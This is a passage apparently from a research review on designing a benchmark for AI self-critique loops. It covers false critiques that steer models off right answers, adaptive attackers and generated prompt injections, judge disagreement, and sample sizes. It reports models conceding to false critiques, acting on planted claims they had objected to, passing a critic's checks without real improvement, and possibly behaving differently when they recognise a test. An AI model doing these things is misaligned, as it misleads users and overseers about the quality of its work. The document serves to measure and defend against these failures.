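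The benchmark needs repeated samples because a model can score differently on two identical runs. Liu and colleagues treated score changes from reruns of unchanged instructions as noise. On a mathematics test with GPT-5.5, two of their three runs found nothing better than the original instructions and so should have returned them unchanged, but those runs scored 8.5 and 5.7 points below the original on the final test. Some variation can remain even when a model always chooses its most likely next word. In Lee's experiment, changing the number of questions processed together changed a few first answers.

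The loop's stopping rule can bias comparisons between rounds. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a coding agent stopped working on a task once its solution passed, and the record repeated that result for later rounds. A simple count of rounds that brought an improvement treated these repeats as failures, so the stronger model looked worse because it finished more tasks early. The tasks left in later rounds were also harder. To avoid both problems, the benchmark should run every round on every item and separately record when the loop would have stopped.

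Scoring each round on only one quality can also hide damage. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, describes an experiment in which GPT-4o repeatedly revised ten secure programs to improve them. After five rounds with no attacker involved, critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%.

The benchmark also needs to score noticing a false critique separately from resisting it. In Lee's test, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies by conceding to the user, but with full replies it gave up only 19.7% of its right answers. Counting every concession as an abandoned answer would greatly overstate the damage. Counting every objection as resistance could understate it, because an agent can object to a planted claim and then act on it anyway.

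### Who decides what was right

If the same tool guides a revision and scores the result, the model can learn to pass the tool's checks without improving the work. *Beyond Passing Tests* found this overlap in Safety Sidecar, a system that used the code-checking program CodeQL in both its revision loop and its evaluation.

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) measured gains on the critic's own check separately from gains on hidden tests. GPT-5.4 mini repaired programs for five rounds with feedback from a security checker. The share that the checker passed as secure rose by 33.3 points, while the share that passed hidden tests of both security and function rose by 25.2, from 61.3% to 86.6%. The hidden tests are stricter, which could explain some of the gap. But the study compared four sources of feedback, and their gains carried over to the hidden tests to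 very different degrees, so a gain on the critic's own measure is an unreliable substitute for a gain on hidden tests.

Using a different language model as the judge reduces the overlap, but the results can depend on which model is chosen. Birhan and colleagues had two models judge the same 1,892 records of attacks on agents. The attack success rate against GPT-5.5 was 64.9% according to Claude Haiku 4.5 and 49.8% according to GPT-5.5. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 34.0% and 41.0% respectively, so changing the judge from Haiku to GPT-5.5 shrank the difference between the two tested models from 31 points to 9. Self-preference may have lowered GPT-5.5's count of successful attacks against itself, but it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 also counted far fewer successful attacks than Haiku did against Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5.

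Judges agree much more when they only have to compare an answer with a reference. In Tsui's check of 238 answers, three models gave the same verdict on 95.0%. MIST compares final answers by fixed rules, without using a model.

Even fixed rules can misjudge a model if a question has more than one good answer. WAFER-QA, the benchmark of critiques backed by real web pages, includes questions on which a careful reader might accept a second answer. For MIST, a second annotator checked every question independently, and the reviewers rejected any for which a careful person might choose either of two answers. A benchmark could keep the rejected questions in a separate set to test whether models say that an issue is open, but it shouldn't count changing an answer on them as giving in.

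#### Work without one right answer

A benchmark made only of checkable questions would leave out much of the work people use self-critique loops for. Tayal and colleagues note that critique grounded in tools works only where something can verify the answer. Results from checkable questions may also be too reassuring. In MIST, GPT-5.5 lost 0.7% of its right answers on numerical questions but 26.4% on yes-or-no questions. A model can recalculate a number, while many of the yes-or-no questions depend on background knowledge. Having only one alternative answer may also make switching easier.

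Planted flaws partly solve this problem, because the experimenter can know that a document has a particular fault even when there is no single correct review of it. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) altered research papers so that their conclusions no longer followed from their results. One alteration changed a claim that a speech model beat certain kinds of earlier system into a claim that it beat all existing models. The study then compared reviews of the original and altered papers, on the expectation that the altered papers would score lower.

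An experimenter could adapt this for the reflection step by saving a draft review that correctly reports the planted flaw, then adding a false critique that calls the paper sound. The cave rate would be the share of revisions that no longer report the flaw. Reviews of the unaltered paper would show how often a critique makes the model report a nonexistent flaw.

### Whether models recognise the test

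A model that recognises a test may check critiques more carefully than it would in ordinary use, and its score would then overstate its usual resistance to steering. The reviewers of MIST had to make sure that misleading text wasn't recognisably adversarial, but people can't reliably judge what a model can detect.

After the scored runs, the experimenter can measure how well the model recognises the benchmark as a test. Asking at that point keeps the question from influencing the revisions. One way is to show the model a mixture of benchmark conversations and similar ordinary ones, ask how likely each is to be a test, and calculate the AUC of its answers. If reasoning traces are available, the experimenter can also count unprompted remarks about being tested, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

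Comparing cave rates between items the model recognises as a test and items it doesn't would be misleading. A clumsy critique is easier both to recognise as part of a test and to reject, so cave rates could be lower on recognised items even if recognition had no effect. It is better to put the same false claim in two settings, such as an exam question and a realistic exchange between colleagues, with a neutral re-ask in each. A larger steering effect in the realistic setting could be due to less recognition, but that setting could also be more persuasive in itself, so the experimenter should check that recognition differs between the two.

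### How existing benchmarks compare

No benchmark described so far meets all nine criteria, and none in the table appears to have checked whether models recognised the test.

| Benchmark or study | Criteria it meets, at least in part | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| MIST, Sun and colleagues | One change only; four of the five matched conditions; ground truth independent of any critic | No draft, neutral repeat, adaptive attacker or later rounds |
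| WAFER-QA, Ming and colleagues | Attacker's access and knowledge; corrections as well as accuracy; several rounds | No neutral re-ask; some questions have a second defensible answer |
| Self-Correction Bench, Tsui | Same error in two places; independent ground truth | Every item contains an error, so there is no cave rate |
| Reply-length study, Lee | Same first answers; caves and corrections together; full replies | No neutral re-ask; one sample and one wording |
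| Tool-feedback study, Zhang and colleagues | Only the tool result changes; a condition without evidence | In most tests the misleading text favours no particular answer |
| Round-by-round study, Zang and colleagues | Separate scores and interventions for each round; a fixed adversarial target | Attack success alone doesn't reveal stubbornness |
| COPEX, Birhan and colleagues | Attacker's access; repeated runs in the test of self-critique | Results depend on the judge; no count of the critic's false alarms |

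Most of these studies had other purposes, so the gaps aren't necessarily faults in them. Sun and colleagues, for instance, say that MIST is not a security test.

### From one item to a score

In a hypothetical benchmark built to these criteria, one item asks for the original price of a jacket that costs $80 after a 20% discount. The right answer is $100. Before testing any model, the experimenter chooses $96 as the adversary's target, the result of mistakenly adding 20% to $80. On other items, the target is a less likely mistake, so that the benchmark doesn't always push models toward errors they already tend to make.

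The model first answers each question four times without any critique. The experimenter picks one answer at random as the draft and records how many of the four were right. Li and colleagues kept only problems that a model had solved in all four attempts, which removes most lucky guesses. On a four-option question, a model that guesses independently each time has a 1 in 4 chance of getting one attempt right and a 1 in 256 chance of getting all four right. But this filter also removes questions near the limit of the model's ability, so this benchmark keeps every draft and reports results separately for the problems solved in all four attempts.

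The saved draft then goes into a new call, where the attacker can write only the critic's message. The neutral message asks the model to review its answer. The true critique confirms $100 if the draft is right and explains the error if it is wrong. The false critique always supports $96, so it approves a draft that gives that answer and objects to any other. The irrelevant message discusses how shops display prices. The model writes five full revisions in each condition.

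Suppose the draft answer is $100 and all five neutral revisions keep it. After the false critique, three revisions change the answer to $96, one changes it to $90, and one keeps $100. The cave rate for this item rises from 0% to 80%, and targeted steering rises from 0% to 60%. One of the $96 revisions first includes the correct objection that the critique takes the percentage of the wrong price, so it counts as noticing the problem without acting on it.

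The experimenter averages these figures over all items. In this invented example, the model started with 720 right drafts and 180 wrong ones.

| Condition | Right drafts that end wrong | Right drafts that end on the target | Wrong drafts that end right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral re-ask | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Irrelevant text | 11% | 2% | 19% |
| True critique | 2% | 0% | 65% |
| False critique | 15% | 9% | 12% |

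The false critique raises the cave rate by 5 points and targeted steering by 7. Targeted steering can rise more because some answers that would have been wrong anyway now match the adversary's target. Irrelevant text raises the cave rate by only 1 point, so distraction explains little of the effect. The 65% correction rate after true critiques shows that the model doesn't simply keep its first answer.

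The experimenter then continues all five conditions for a fixed number of rounds and scores each answer. The experimenter tests the adaptive attacker in a separate run and reports its success after one, five and ten tries.

### How many questions it takes

A benchmark with too few tasks will miss real differences. *Audit the Scaffold* found no significant effect of the kind of feedback a coding agent received, but calculated that its test had only an 11% chance of detecting one. It would have needed seven to nine times as many tasks for an 80% chance. Its result is therefore almost no evidence about whether the kind of feedback mattered.

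Suppose the benchmark has to tell a cave rate of 10% from one of 15%. It should detect a true difference of this size 80% of the time (80% power), and wrongly report a difference only 5% of the time when there is none (the 5% level). If different questions go into the two conditions, the usual formula for the number of initially right answers in each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

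where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two cave rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With these rates,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 683

A common variant of the formula gives 686, so about 690 per condition is a safe round figure. Only questions that the model first answers correctly count towards this figure, so a model that gets 80% right would need about 863 questions per condition, and one that gets 30% right would need 2,300.

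Pairing usually reduces the number, because the same draft goes through both conditions and hard questions can't end up in one condition by chance. What matters then is how often the two conditions give different results. If *d* is the share of right drafts that cave in one condition but not the other, the approximate number needed is

*n* = (1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − 0.05²))² / 0.05²

Suppose 10% of drafts cave after the neutral re-ask, and 7% cave after both the neutral re-ask and the false critique. Then 3% cave only after the neutral re-ask and 8% only after the false critique, so *d*, the share that cave in just one condition, is 11%, and *n*, the number of drafts needed per condition, is about 343. If every draft that caves after the neutral re-ask also caves after the false critique, *d* falls to 5% and *n* to 155. If caving in one condition is unrelated to caving in the other, *d* is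 22% and *n* is 688, so pairing barely reduces the number needed per condition. It still halves the number of drafts to collect, because each draft is used in both conditions. Zhang and colleagues analysed their matched runs with exact McNemar tests and a bootstrap that resamples pairs.

More revisions of the same draft add less information than new questions. If *m* revisions of one draft have a correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With five revisions and a correlation of 0.6, that is about 1.5. Treating 700 revisions of 140 drafts as 700 separate results would greatly understate the uncertainty. The experimenter should average the revisions of each draft first, then calculate the uncertainty across questions.

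Measuring correction rates can require even more questions, because strong models make few mistakes. A model that gets 96% of 1,000 questions right produces only 40 wrong drafts. If it corrects half of them, the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from roughly 35% to 65%.

### Fixed drafts, ageing attacks and leaked questions

A fixed draft may be less natural than one the model writes as it goes. This is a serious concern for planted errors, because models in Tsui's tests corrected their own mistakes far less often than most planted ones. It is less of a concern for saved drafts, because the model under test wrote them.

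Saved drafts differ between models, so two models face somewhat different tests, and a strong model may produce too few wrong drafts to measure corrections. Giving every model the same planted drafts solves both problems but is less realistic. The benchmark should include both kinds of draft and report their results separately. Tests of planted reasoning traces will mostly have to use open models, which allow such editing.

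Fixed attacks also go out of date. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI uses an attacking model to generate prompt injections and adds them to the training of its other models. OpenAI has done so since GPT-5.2, using earlier versions of the attacking model. A newer model may therefore resist old attacks because it was trained on similar ones, but still be vulnerable to new ones. A fixed set is still useful for tracking whether old weaknesses return, provided the benchmark also runs an adaptive attacker against each new model and dates every result.

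Published questions can leak into training data. Sun and colleagues argue that this does limited harm to MIST, because SC2W counts only questions the model already gets right, and a model can know an answer and still abandon it. Their results give this some support. GPT-5.5 lost 13.0% of its right answers on questions adapted from public tests and only 1.0% on newly written ones, so any memorisation of the public questions didn't make the model hard to mislead on them. However, the new questions were longer and contained the information needed to answer them, which probably made misleading text easier to reject.

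Leaked critiques are a greater danger than leaked answers because a model trained on them could learn to reject those particular arguments. The benchmark's owners can publish the procedure and a sample of items, keep a private set for scoring, and write new critiques for each release. If a model does much better on the public items than on private ones of the same kind, its public score doesn't measure how well it handles criticism it hasn't seen.
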